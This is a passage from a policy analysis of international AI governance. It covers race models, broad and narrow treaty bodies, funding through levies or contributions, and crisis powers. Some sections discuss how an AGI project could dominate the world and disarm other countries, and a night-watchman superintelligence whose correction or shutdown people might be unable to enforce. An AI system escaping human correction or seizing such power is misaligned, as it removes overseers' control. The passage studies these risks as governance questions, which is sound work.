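A body that only forbids things has little to offer a country without frontier AI. Such a country was not going to train a forbidden system, and it would be asked to accept inspections and give up the chance to catch up later. Several designs therefore add joint research and benefit-sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a suggestion that sharing AI might appeal to the leading countries too, if it gave their companies a larger market.

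A ban also does not reduce the prize for winning the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure anyone can be that superintelligence is possible.

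Both governments pause if both fear a loss of control enough, and both race if neither does. The temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. At some levels of fear in between, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. A government with a comfortable lead can also pause while the follower races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. They use their model to argue for a moratorium, but this result also supports a body with a broader mandate. If members shared the economic and scientific results of AI, losing the race would hurt a member less, and a government could prefer to stop even if it feared catastrophe less.

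They admit there is little room for a moratorium now but argue there will be more as fear of losing control spreads. Part of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are weak indicators of what governments will do.

A follower may find breadth attractive for the same reason that a leader does not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using controls built into AI chips to support treaties, warns that a state far enough ahead may refuse to sign, but adds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race could gain from joining if the race is dangerous enough and the prize is not too large. If the leader still refuses, the follower could offer concessions.

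This differs from the case in which the leader pauses alone, because a leader in Roussel and colleagues' model can slow down for safety and still win if its lead is large enough. A treaty that shared the technology would take that lead away.

### A worked illustration

These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the two arguments fit together. A leading state and a follower can set up either a narrow body or a broad one. The narrow body removes 6 units of risk for each state, and each gives up 2 units of freedom and money. The broad body removes 9 units of risk for each, but the follower gives up 3 units of freedom and money, and the leader might give up 6 or 11, depending on how much it has to share.

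| Arrangement | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow body | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 8 |
| Broad body that costs the leader 11 | 9 − 11 = −2 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 4 |
| Broad body that costs the leader 6 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 |
| The same, after the follower pays the leader 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

If the broad body costs the leader 11, no payment between the two can make both prefer it to the narrow one, because they would have only 4 units to divide and each can already get 4 from the narrow body. If it costs the leader 6, they would have 9 units to divide, one more than the narrow body would give them together, and any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. A payment of 1.5 divides the extra unit equally.

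The break-even cost is 7, because the broad body then produces 18 − 3 − 7 = 8, the same as the narrow body. If the cost is below 5, the leader would prefer the broad body even without a payment. A leader that is further ahead probably gives up more by sharing, so governments may find a broad body easier to agree on before anyone has a large lead.

The illustration assumes that both states obey, but a state that cheated in secret would benefit from the other's restraint while keeping its own programme. The follower also has to deliver what it promised in return, which may be hard to guarantee if the promise is a political concession spread over many years.

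It also leaves out uncertainty. Suppose the leader thinks both bodies would reduce its risk by only half as much. It would still gain 1 from the narrow body but lose 1.5 from the cheaper broad one. The follower could pay the leader at most 2 before preferring the narrow body. That would leave the leader with 0.5, less than the 1 it would gain from the narrow body. Doubt about the danger therefore weakens the case for the broad body more than the case for the narrow one.

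Finally, a body's powers may grow. If the leader thinks there is a one-half probability that the narrow body will become the broad one, which costs the leader 11, its expected gain from joining falls from 4 to 1. It would do better to stay out if that probability were above two-thirds. Alesina and colleagues describe this problem, and a narrow mandate solves it only if governments believe the mandate will stay narrow.

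### Hard and soft institutions

Governments could also begin with an informal body and give it real powers later. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend this for AI. They call a rule hard if it is binding, if it is precise or can be made precise later, and if a third party has authority to interpret and enforce it. A rule that is weaker in any of these respects is soft. They set out six trade-offs between hard and soft rules.

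| Hard institutions | Soft institutions | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's view for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | Flexible cooperation | Violations will be hard to detect, which favours binding rules, but governments don't yet agree on enough to write them |
| Power delegated to a central body | State autonomy | Strong enforcement will probably be indispensable one day, but governments will not delegate security matters at first |
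| Members pool information | Members keep information to themselves | Governments guard knowledge of important technologies, though a binding treaty would need more openness |
| Lower costs in the long run | Lower costs at the start | Governments need to act quickly, which favours agreements that are easy to conclude |
| Large central administration | Small administration | A small staff is enough until there are binding rules to run |
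| Suited to routine problems | Suited to crises and uncertainty | AI is too new and unpredictable for routine procedures |

On several of these points, Erdélyi and Goldsmith think hard rules would be better eventually, but that governments will accept only soft ones now. They were writing about AI regulation in general. The main weakness of soft rules is that states are less likely to obey them, which is much more serious for catastrophic risk because a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

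Starting soft also leads governments to expect the body's powers to grow, which may keep wary ones away. One remedy is to require separate consent for each new power. Bayer would add later subjects through optional protocols, so a government could sign the first agreement and refuse the rest. But the country that others most want to restrain can refuse too, as some countries have refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Cihon and colleagues mention sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation, which let members end a power that has outlived its purpose. These provisions make joining less risky but give every member a regular opportunity to weaken the body.

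### How an AGI project could become a world government

A common body might also gain power without any vote, simply because of what it builds. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to develop AGI could become a de facto world government. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers learn how to align AGI, so somebody has to choose what to align it to. By default, the project's governing board has the last word, including when the written rules are unclear or need changing.
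2. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems speed up further progress in AI.
3. The project gets so far ahead that it can dominate everyone else, unless others stop it quickly. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent them from developing superintelligence.
4. The project then decides what happens to the world, including whether to give any power back.

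The conclusion depends on every step. If alignment fails, the board does not control the AI. If progress is slow or competitors catch up, nobody gets a decisive lead. Forethought calls the third step speculative and doesn't know how fast or concentrated the progress would be, but thinks the possibility is serious enough to plan for.

A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, since its own government could monitor it and take it over. A project run by several governments is more likely to end up there than one run by a single government, because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer strong opponents. Forethought still prefers the joint project because it worries most about autocracy, and the other governments could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

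The recommendations that follow resemble the voting and profit-sharing rules of "Intelsat for AGI". Votes should be weighted, because if every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. The weights should also be fixed, because otherwise a country might multiply its votes by creating digital citizens or raising children in artificial wombs. Benefits for outsiders should give them less reason to steal the models or attack the project.

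Forethought also defends its preference for a coalition of democracies by arguing that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. Counting this way makes the exclusion of several billion people seem minor. Feasibility is a more convincing reason to prefer a coalition of democracies.

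The most useful recommendation is to make the first rules temporary. Nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, and AI may later help people do it better. The founders would agree to renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did.

But an end date helps only if the weaker members still have bargaining power when it arrives. A government that controlled a superintelligence could ignore the deadline. The treaty would have to make something stop automatically on that date, such as the project's ability to run its most capable models, and the other members would have to be able to enforce this without the strongest member's help.

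A confederal body with its own laboratory could follow this route to world government, but a body that only prohibits AGI could not, because it never has an AGI to direct.

### Objections to a world government

Robin Hanson, an economist, thinks a world government would be dangerous even if it began well. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person has to get through about 1,000 months without a suicidal mood. Governments also go through periods of bad judgement. When one of many independent powers destroys itself, the others take over its land and resources, but nobody would be left to do so if a world government destroyed itself.

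Small risks add up over such long periods. Suppose, for illustration, that a world government had a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake each year. Its chance of lasting a century would be about 90%, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 37%.

Hanson's readers replied that well-designed governments protect themselves from sudden moods, for instance by spreading elections over several years. One also pointed out that a power bent on destruction might destroy everyone else along with itself, as the United States and Russia already could, so having fewer such powers might be safer.

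That reply is strong in the case of AI. If ten independent states each had a 0.1% yearly chance of an error that killed everyone, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Competition protects the world from mistakes that stay within one country, such as bad economic policy, but increases the danger when any one country's mistake can destroy the rest. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to keep a common authority out of most subjects, but a poor reason to leave dangerous AI development to competition.

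In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he lists three old worries about a world government, that it might rot, destroy civilisation or forbid people to settle space. He doubts that existing forms of government could manage a whole world for long, and worries more that a better method might succeed. His example is futarchy, his own proposal, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy given the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals while the population comfortably dwindled to nothing. The same concern applies to an AI authority, because the features that would make it effective would also make its errors harder to undo.

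The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried about totalitarianism. He argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states last only if their leaders can find committed successors. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see tends to weaken their faith in the system. A world government would remove that outside example. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan warned that uniting against a threat to humanity might be more dangerous than the threat, though he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

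Neither economist's objection fully applies to a treaty that leaves members with their own armies, laws and economies. Both apply more strongly when leaving is harder, as it would be under the halt Scher and colleagues propose.

### Giving the job to an AI system

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the leading powers build a superintelligence and give it the minimal mandate. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The proposal assumes that developers have solved alignment, that the United States and China are racing, and that superintelligence is a year or two away.

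The AI would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the invasion would fail, then destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely let other countries have more capable AI. The major powers would agree on its duties beforehand and check that its developers had trained it to carry them out.

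The AI's duties soon go beyond the minimum. It would also prevent extortion in negotiations, early claims to parts of space, and the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule. Each added duty gives some government a reason not to join. One reader doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, and thought the extra duties would make the plan fail. The author suggests that getting China to join might require an exemption for Taiwan, which would permit the kind of invasion the system is meant to prevent.

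Another reader raised the problem that countries bargain today knowing war is possible if talks fail. If the AI ruled out war, the result of every negotiation would depend on what happened instead when talks failed. Existing property rights might serve as the default on Earth, but nobody owns the resources of space, so governments would have to settle questions that the proposal is meant to postpone.

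Retiring the AI or changing its duties would require a consensus of the major powers. This protects each of them from the others, but any one of them that liked the arrangement could keep it in place indefinitely.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a similar arrangement with better safeguards. A superintelligent system would have a limited task, such as checking compliance with a treaty, while human institutions kept all other powers, could suspend or dissolve it, and had to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. It still fails four of six tests for a governing institution:

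- Legitimacy. Citizens could not judge its reasons, because even full access to its reasoning would not make that reasoning understandable to them.
- Freedom from domination. Even if it never abused its power, people would have no effective way to stop it from doing so.
- Limits on scope. It would outperform human institutions at almost everything, so there would always be a case for giving it more to do.
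- Resilience. If everyone depended on one system, its failure could be catastrophic.

The two remaining tests are accountability and whether people can correct the system or shut it down. Rost thinks that technical progress might solve these problems and that better institutions might deal with scope and resilience. Legitimacy and domination would need new political theory.

Existing institutions can be weak in one respect and strong in another. A central bank may be hard to understand, for example, but its leaders have to testify to legislators, who can replace them or change its mandate. With a superintelligence, all of these checks would depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so they would tend to fail together.

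The tests come from democratic theory, which assumes that rulers and citizens have similar minds, so an obvious objection is that a superintelligence was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks doing well on accountability and sentencing software doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can be passed. Even so, the failure on legitimacy follows almost directly from defining the system as too intelligent for people to understand.

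The analysis of scope is more informative because it also applies to authorities run by people. Rost describes three ways a limited mandate grows. Legislatures give the body new subjects because it handled the old ones well. The body exceeds its powers in an emergency, and governments approve afterwards because the action worked. Problems also overlap, so an institution responsible for one has a reason to get involved in another. A written list of powers helps mainly with the third, and only if an independent court or panel can rule on what the list covers.

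Rost also suggests using several AI systems that check one another. The night-watchman proposal includes a version of this, in which a Chinese system oversees the United States and its allies and an American system oversees everyone else. The world would no longer depend on a single system. But if the American system tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tried to block that intervention, the two governments would still need some way to decide which system should prevail.

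## Taxing powers: the record of common budgets and the AI proposals

Even an AI authority with a narrow task would need money, and whoever supplied it could threaten to stop. The authority could ask member governments for contributions, charge companies a levy, or live on income from property it owned. Contributions would leave most of the power with governments, because each could pay late or not at all. A levy would shift some of that power to the authority, which would no longer have to persuade finance ministers every year, though it would still need national courts to collect from companies that refused to pay. Owning property could make the authority almost independent, as long as the property earned income and nobody seized it.

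### Contributions: the American Congress before 1789

Under the Articles of Confederation, the American Congress could not tax anyone. It added up the cost of the war and its debts, divided the total among the states, and asked each legislature to raise its share. The states had a legal duty to meet these requests, known as requisitions, but Congress could not force them to pay.

In October 1781 Congress asked the states for $8 million. By early 1784 it had received less than $1.5 million. The states kept slowly paying off this first request as new ones arrived, and paid a smaller share of the later ones. The legal historian Calvin Johnson found that the requisition of August 1786, for about $3.8 million, brought in $663. Totals for the whole period vary, partly because Congress let states pay partly in certificates instead of coin. In 1787 the Treasury printed a *Schedule of requisitions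 on the several states*, which listed each state's quota, payments and balance due, but Congress had no power to collect what was owed.

The American states had enough money between them to pay for a national army when farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, but they did not contribute it, and Massachusetts put down the revolt with militia that Boston merchants helped to finance. Dougherty's *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2009) quotes the Virginian politician Edmund Randolph's explanation that every state used the others' probable failure to contribute as its excuse. An army protects even the states that have not paid for it, and a body that prevents an AI catastrophe would also protect countries that have not funded it.

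Congress then sought a tax of its own. In February 1781 it asked for the power to collect import duties, which needed the agreement of every state, as Financial History (2017) notes. Rhode Island refused. The request finally failed in December 1782, according to *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) from CSAC, a University of Wisconsin centre that studies the American constitution. Three months later, a committee that included Hamilton and Madison proposed a new 5% duty. To make the revised plan more acceptable, Congress limited it to 25 years and let the states appoint the collectors, but this time New York refused.

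An AI authority that began with contributions could likewise remain dependent on them if its members had to agree unanimously to any later levy. If its founders think it will need a levy, they should probably put one in the first treaty.

### Contributions today: the United Nations and the IAEA

Modern governments are better at paying than the American states were. By 30 September 2026, 141 members of the United Nations had paid their share of that year's regular budget in full, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). But the budget depends heavily on two countries. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarises a report for the US Congress, puts the budget at $3.45 billion, the American share at 22% and the Chinese share at 20%.

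The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to a UN official quoted in The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says* (2026). The UN ended that year with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues. By 30 April 2026 unpaid dues had reached about $2.8 billion, according to a UN press release (2026), and the UN's head of management warned that the remaining cash would last only until mid-August.

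In September the United States paid $725 million and China $641 million, together about 40% of the year's budget. At the end of that month members still owed $1.46 billion. The United States owed $1.31 billion of this, plus $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Some of the peacekeeping debt stems from a 1994 law in which the US Congress capped the country's share at 25%. The UN currently charges it 26.15%, so the debt grows even when the United States pays everything its own law allows.

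The UN can do little about this. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, as Venezuela did over a debt of $38 million, but not in the Security Council, where the United States has its veto. The UN's own rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit unspent money back to members, even if it had never received that money. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* reports that a committee of the General Assembly agreed in 2026 to end this practice.

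Governments can also control a body by freezing its budget. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget at €442.1 million for 2026, the same as the year before. The agency's staff had asked only for an increase to cover rising prices, which members refused. The IAEA has gained 20 members in ten years and now monitors a record amount of nuclear material. Verification gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget. Another €159.4 million of planned operating work has no regular funding, so the agency must seek voluntary donations. In May 2026 the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, pointed out that the draft for 2027 would again omit the price adjustment, a real cut of 3.8% a year.

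A frozen budget might hurt an AI authority more than it hurts the IAEA. The authority's inspectors would have to keep up with the engineers of very rich companies, and the number of chips to check would probably grow much faster than the number of reactors.

### A levy on firms: the Coal and Steel Community

Under its treaty, the European Coal and Steel Community's High Authority charged coal and steel companies a percentage of the value of their output. It could set any rate up to 1% without asking governments. A higher rate needed a two-thirds majority in the Council of national ministers, so no single country could block an increase.

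In *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, De Feo (2015) reports that the High Authority ran the levy with a very small staff. It identified 574 mining companies and 434 iron and steel companies and appointed 20 banks to collect from them. Under *High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC* (1952), each company reported its output every month. The High Authority fixed an average value for each product, so it mainly needed to know how much a company had produced, not what it had charged its customers. A company that paid late owed an extra 1% for each month of delay.

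The rate started at 0.3% in January 1953 and rose in steps to 0.9% by July. It then fell to 0.45% in 1956, 0.35% in 1957 and 0.2% in 1963. Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, gives 0.29% for 1973 to 1979 and 0.31% from 1980.

The levy paid for staff, research and help for workers who had to change jobs. It also allowed the High Authority to borrow, because lenders could see that it had a steady income. In 1954 the Authority borrowed $100 million from the American government and lent it on for industrial investment and workers' housing. A reliable levy can therefore finance projects that cost much more than it raises in a year.

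In practice the High Authority was less independent than its treaty allowed. De Feo found that it always consulted the Council before setting the rate, even when it had no duty to. The parliamentary assembly had no formal say either, but it complained after a reduction in 1955 and gradually gained influence. When the High Authority wanted to keep the rate at 0.35% in the early 1960s, a parliamentary committee asked for 0.3%, and the High Authority gave way.

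A harder test came during the steel crisis, when the 1978 budget was short by 32 million units of account, the Community's accounting currency. The European Commission, which had replaced the High Authority, could have closed the gap by raising the levy from 0.29% to 0.38%. The new rate would have been far below the legal ceiling and needed nobody's permission, but struggling companies would have had to pay more. The Commission instead asked member states to hand over their customs duties on coal and steel. They refused, but made a special contribution of 32 million. Parliament warned that this endangered the Community's financial independence, and De Feo thinks it gave governments back some control over the budget.

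If the proposed increase of 0.09 percentage points would have raised 32 million, the existing levy was bringing in about 103 million and the legal maximum would have brought in about 356 million. The Commission left more than two-thirds of its taxing power unused and asked governments for money. An AI authority might do the same in a slump, especially if its members saw their AI companies as national champions.

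The levy also relied on national governments for enforcement. If a company refused to pay, the High Authority's decision was legally enforceable, but only through the courts and officials of the country where the company was located. This worked among six friendly countries that had accepted a common court. The later European treaties did not give the Commission a similar levy, which suggests that governments did not want to repeat the arrangement on a larger scale.

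When the ECSC's treaty expired in 2002, the European Community took over its remaining assets, which had been built up through the levy, and has since used the income from them to fund coal and steel research.

### Income from property: the International Seabed Authority

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters to be the common heritage of mankind. It set up the International Seabed Authority to manage them on everyone's behalf, and its drafters expected mining to pay for much of the Authority's work.

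A company would pay $500,000 to apply for a contract and then $1 million a year. Once it began producing, it could choose between a charge of 5% of the metals' value, rising later to 12%, and a lower charge plus a share of its profits. The Seabed Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Each applicant would have to offer two sites of similar value, and the Seabed Authority would keep one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Governments would lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee loans for the rest. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms if it could not buy similar equipment elsewhere.

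President Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. By the early 1990s the convention was about to take effect without most of the countries that had the money and technology to mine. An agreement of 1994 brought many of them in by removing much of what they disliked:

- It cancelled the fixed schedule of production charges and profit shares. Future rates would have to be similar to those for mining on land.
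- It postponed the annual fee until commercial production began.
- It ended the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine and to sell it technology.
- It left the Enterprise's work to the Seabed Authority's secretariat for the time being, and required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures.

The United States never ratified either text. As of 2025 nobody had mined the international seabed commercially, so the Seabed Authority still relied on member contributions and fees from companies exploring for minerals. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under American law, which would let a company bypass the Authority.

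This is a discouraging precedent for joint ownership of AI, which would probably be harder to achieve. Nobody was mining the seabed in 1982, so governments did not have to take anything away from a working industry, yet the rich ones still insisted on better terms. AI data centres already have powerful owners, so a common body that wanted to fund itself from data-centre earnings would have to buy existing centres, seize them or build its own.

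### What the AI designs say about money

Most AI proposals rely on contributions from members. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would fund its agency through assessed contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, and the executive council would set minimum and maximum shares. Members could give extra money for safety research and for helping other countries build expertise. Inspections would apparently stay in the regular budget, which is sensible because a donor could otherwise choose which inspections to pay for.

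On the UN's present scale, the United States and China, the two countries the agency would most need to inspect, would together pay 42% of its budget. A maximum share could make the agency less dependent on them. If the council limited every country to 10%, the two would pay 20% together, and everyone else would have to pay about 38% more than on the UN scale. Smaller countries might consider this worth paying for an agency that could survive the loss of its largest member. They might also object to lowering the shares of the two countries creating most of the danger.

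Under the draft, the conference of all parties would adopt the budget, and each party would have one vote. Large contributors have objected to equal votes on budgets before. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law to reduce American payments to the UN unless votes on the budget reflected what each country paid. The next year, the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on its budgets.

Christoph divides the money for his UN organisation into three funds. Governments would provide 70% of the core fund for staff and routine monitoring, with shares based on economic output and AI capacity. The remaining 30% would come from partnerships with companies and from an endowment. A technology fund would draw equally on the leading AI countries and the leading companies, with extra income from grants and licences. A fund for developing countries would get 40% of its money from development banks and the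 rest from richer governments and companies. The organisation would also have an emergency reserve.

This spreads the risk better than a single source, but the technology fund would pay for the system that tracks the world's computing power. The companies under surveillance would supply half of its basic funding, and Christoph does not say that their contributions would be compulsory. Companies would also sit on both bodies that approve the annual budget. The quarterly outside audits he proposes would reveal misuse of the money but would not prevent a company from withholding it. A compulsory charge would be safer, because a company could not bargain over it each year.

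Forethought's joint company sells shares instead. If countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10%, the investors holding the other 90% would have to cover the whole cost. For a $1 trillion training run, the United States would then pay about $578 billion for its 52%, the other eight founders $167 billion and later buyers $256 billion.

Investors expect profits, which gives them a reason to pay that UN members lack. But they would have to provide most of the money before there were any profits, and no other founder could replace the United States if it stopped paying halfway. Forethought proposes selling the later shares in stages to finance successive training runs, which would give buyers a new chance to demand better terms at each sale. If the company built AGI, it could earn enough revenue to no longer need new investment, and its members would then lose the financial control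 they had at the beginning.

#### Taxing AI profits without a common treasury

Governments could also agree on tax rates and keep the revenue themselves. In *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, Windfall Trust expects AI to shift income from wages to the profits of a few very large companies. Governments tax wages more heavily than profits, and Google already pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue. Windfall Trust would therefore build on two measures that more than 140 countries agreed to in talks at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

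Under Pillar One, the largest multinational companies would pay some tax where their customers are. It would apply to a quarter of a company's profits above a 10% margin. If a company earned $30 billion on sales of $100 billion, $20 billion would be above the margin, and governments would divide the right to tax $5 billion of that. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax $500 million. Windfall Trust proposes gradually raising the taxable share from a quarter to as much as half.

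Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinationals. Windfall Trust suggests that a minimum of perhaps 25% could raise at least another $400 billion a year. It admits that companies might split themselves up to avoid higher rates, and that the plan would be politically difficult.

An AI levy would face the same American opposition that the existing measures have already met. Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections, and Pillar Two is going ahead without applying to American multinationals. The United States won this exemption even though the revenue would have gone to national treasuries, including its own. It would have more reason to object if the money went to an international body with power over its AI companies.

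### A worked example: a levy on AI spending

None of these designs includes a levy like the ECSC's, but its potential revenue is easy to estimate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results and reported by Tom's Hardware. A 0.1% levy on that amount would raise about $725 million. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the total is probably higher now, and each additional $10 billion would add $10 million to the levy. Much of this spending is on data centres, though some is on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

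The IAEA's regular budget is about $508 million at an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that companies based in other countries spend $100 billion.

| Levy on capital spending | Raised from the four companies | Compared with the IAEA's regular budget | Raised from companies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | $508 million | The same | $70 million |
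| 0.1% | $725 million | 1.4 times | $100 million |
| 1% | $7.25 billion | 14 times | $1 billion |

An authority with a minimal mandate could therefore fund an inspectorate as large as the whole IAEA at a rate far below any the ECSC charged. The monitoring equipment in Plan A would cost more, at an estimated 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, but still within the table's range. Joint development would need much more money. Two years of the 1% levy would not quite pay for the $15 billion laboratory that Guerreschi's campaign has in mind, and paying for Forethought's trillion-dollar training run would take 138 years of the levy.

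All four companies are American, so if the US Congress forbade them to pay, the authority would lose $725 million of the $825 million raised by a 0.1% levy, or 88%. If it were funded under the UN's scale of contributions and the US withheld its share, it would lose 22%. A levy on AI companies could therefore make the authority four times as dependent on one government, although levies are meant to make common bodies less dependent on governments. The ECSC avoided this problem because it could charge about a thousand companies in six countries.

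At a rate of 1%, companies outside the United States would still provide $1 billion, about twice the IAEA's budget. The authority could survive on that for a while. But those companies would be paying for inspections while their larger American competitors paid nothing, and their governments would probably not tolerate this for long.

The authority could instead charge for something that American companies have to buy abroad. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could collect a charge on each sale. This would protect the authority from an American refusal, but the Dutch government could then withhold the money instead. The United States could also retaliate by restricting ASML's access to the American parts it uses.

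A levy on AI spending creates another problem for a body that may have to stop AI development. If the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues took effect, companies would build fewer data centres, and the authority's income would fall just when it had the most to inspect. Its officials would also know that some of them could lose their jobs if they made a strict decision. The ECSC had less of this conflict because it wanted its industries to grow. A levy on the number of chips in use would provide steadier income than one on new spending, though a halt would eventually reduce that income too.

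An endowment would avoid most of these difficulties and would let the authority keep operating if a member stopped paying. At a return of 4% after inflation, about $12.7 billion would support an inspectorate the size of the IAEA indefinitely. The 1% levy would raise that amount in less than two years if every company paid and the authority spent nothing. Alternatively, governments could contribute the money when they signed the treaty.

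A government could still freeze any of the endowment held in its own banks, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so the authority would need to spread its money among several countries. Members would also give up the annual budget vote, which is one of the few ways to discipline an international body that has started to exceed its powers. They might accept this for an agency that only inspects data centres, but they would have good reason to refuse it for one that also had emergency powers.

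## Crisis powers: past emergencies, the incidents of 2026 and the AI proposals

Emergency powers would let an authority act before its members had agreed on what to do. Using them takes five steps:

1. Being told. Someone who knows about the danger has to report it.
2. Declaring an emergency. A person or a council decides that the ordinary rules no longer apply.
3. Ordering action. The authority tells governments or companies what to do.
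4. Carrying it out. Someone with access to the machines, factories or borders does it.
5. Ending it. The authority gives up its extra powers.

Three older bodies have had to deal with emergencies, and each was weak at different steps.

### Nuclear accidents

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish power station noticed radioactive contamination on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, IAEA members adopted one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping countries respond to them.

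Under the first, a country must immediately report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The government responsible for the site decides whether the accident meets this description, without a vote or a declaration of emergency. Under the second, a country can ask the IAEA and other members for help, but it stays in charge on its own territory. The agency can inspect nuclear material and send experts, but cannot order an evacuation or shut down a reactor.

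Japan reported the Fukushima accident of March 2011, but the head of the IAEA still flew to Tokyo six days after the earthquake to ask for better information. Governments made their own decisions about how far people should stay from the plant. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres, while the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away.

A country can also stay silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source. It could also have argued that it had no duty to report the release, because the levels abroad were harmless. The reporting duty also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, which countries may report voluntarily. An AI convention with a similar exception would not require countries to report incidents involving military systems.

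### Health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has more power to declare an emergency. Under regulations its members adopted in 2005, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and another 24 to report it if it may threaten other countries. The director-general can declare an international emergency if the outbreak is extraordinary, could spread across borders and may need a coordinated response.

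Governments have no vote on the declaration. A committee of experts advises the director-general, who can overrule it. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although nine advisers were against it and six in favour.

In practice, the WHO has taken weeks or months to declare an emergency. It learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 and declared an emergency only on 30 January 2020, a week after its advisers had met and failed to agree. In 2014 it took more than four months to declare one over Ebola in West Africa.

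The declaration also had less effect than the WHO hoped. The WHO advised against restricting travel, but many governments restricted it anyway. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of the WHO's members, called February 2020 a lost month because so many countries waited to see what would happen.

The WHO's recommendations are not binding, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. He kept renewing those on COVID-19 until the emergency ended in May 2023. An expiry date means someone has to reconsider the measures, but it does not ensure that they end.

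### The steel crisis

The European Coal and Steel Community could give companies binding orders. If demand for coal or steel collapsed and milder measures were not enough, its High Authority could declare a "manifest crisis" and set a production quota for each company. It first had to consult producers, workers and consumers, and then get the assent of the Council of national ministers. A majority of the Council was enough, provided it included large producing countries.

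In 1959, with unsold coal piling up at the mines, the High Authority asked for quotas and the Council refused. The European Commission, which later replaced the High Authority, did obtain quotas for steel. When demand fell sharply in the mid-1970s, the Commission first tried voluntary limits and minimum prices. The producers' voluntary agreement broke down in the summer of 1980. In early October, after five years of crisis, the Commission asked for compulsory quotas, and the Council agreed less than four weeks later, after West Germany had won concessions.

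Companies mostly kept to their quotas because the Commission could fine them for producing too much. The German steelmaker Klöckner challenged its quotas and fines in the European Court of Justice and lost.

The first quotas covered the period to June 1981, but the Community kept extending the system until June 1988, even though the treaty made quotas easy to end. If any government proposed ending them, they would stop unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them. Most governments apparently preferred protecting steel companies to open competition.

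The Community had little trouble with the first step because the levy already required companies to report their output every month. The crisis also unfolded slowly enough for ministers to bargain. An AI authority would probably have much less information and time.

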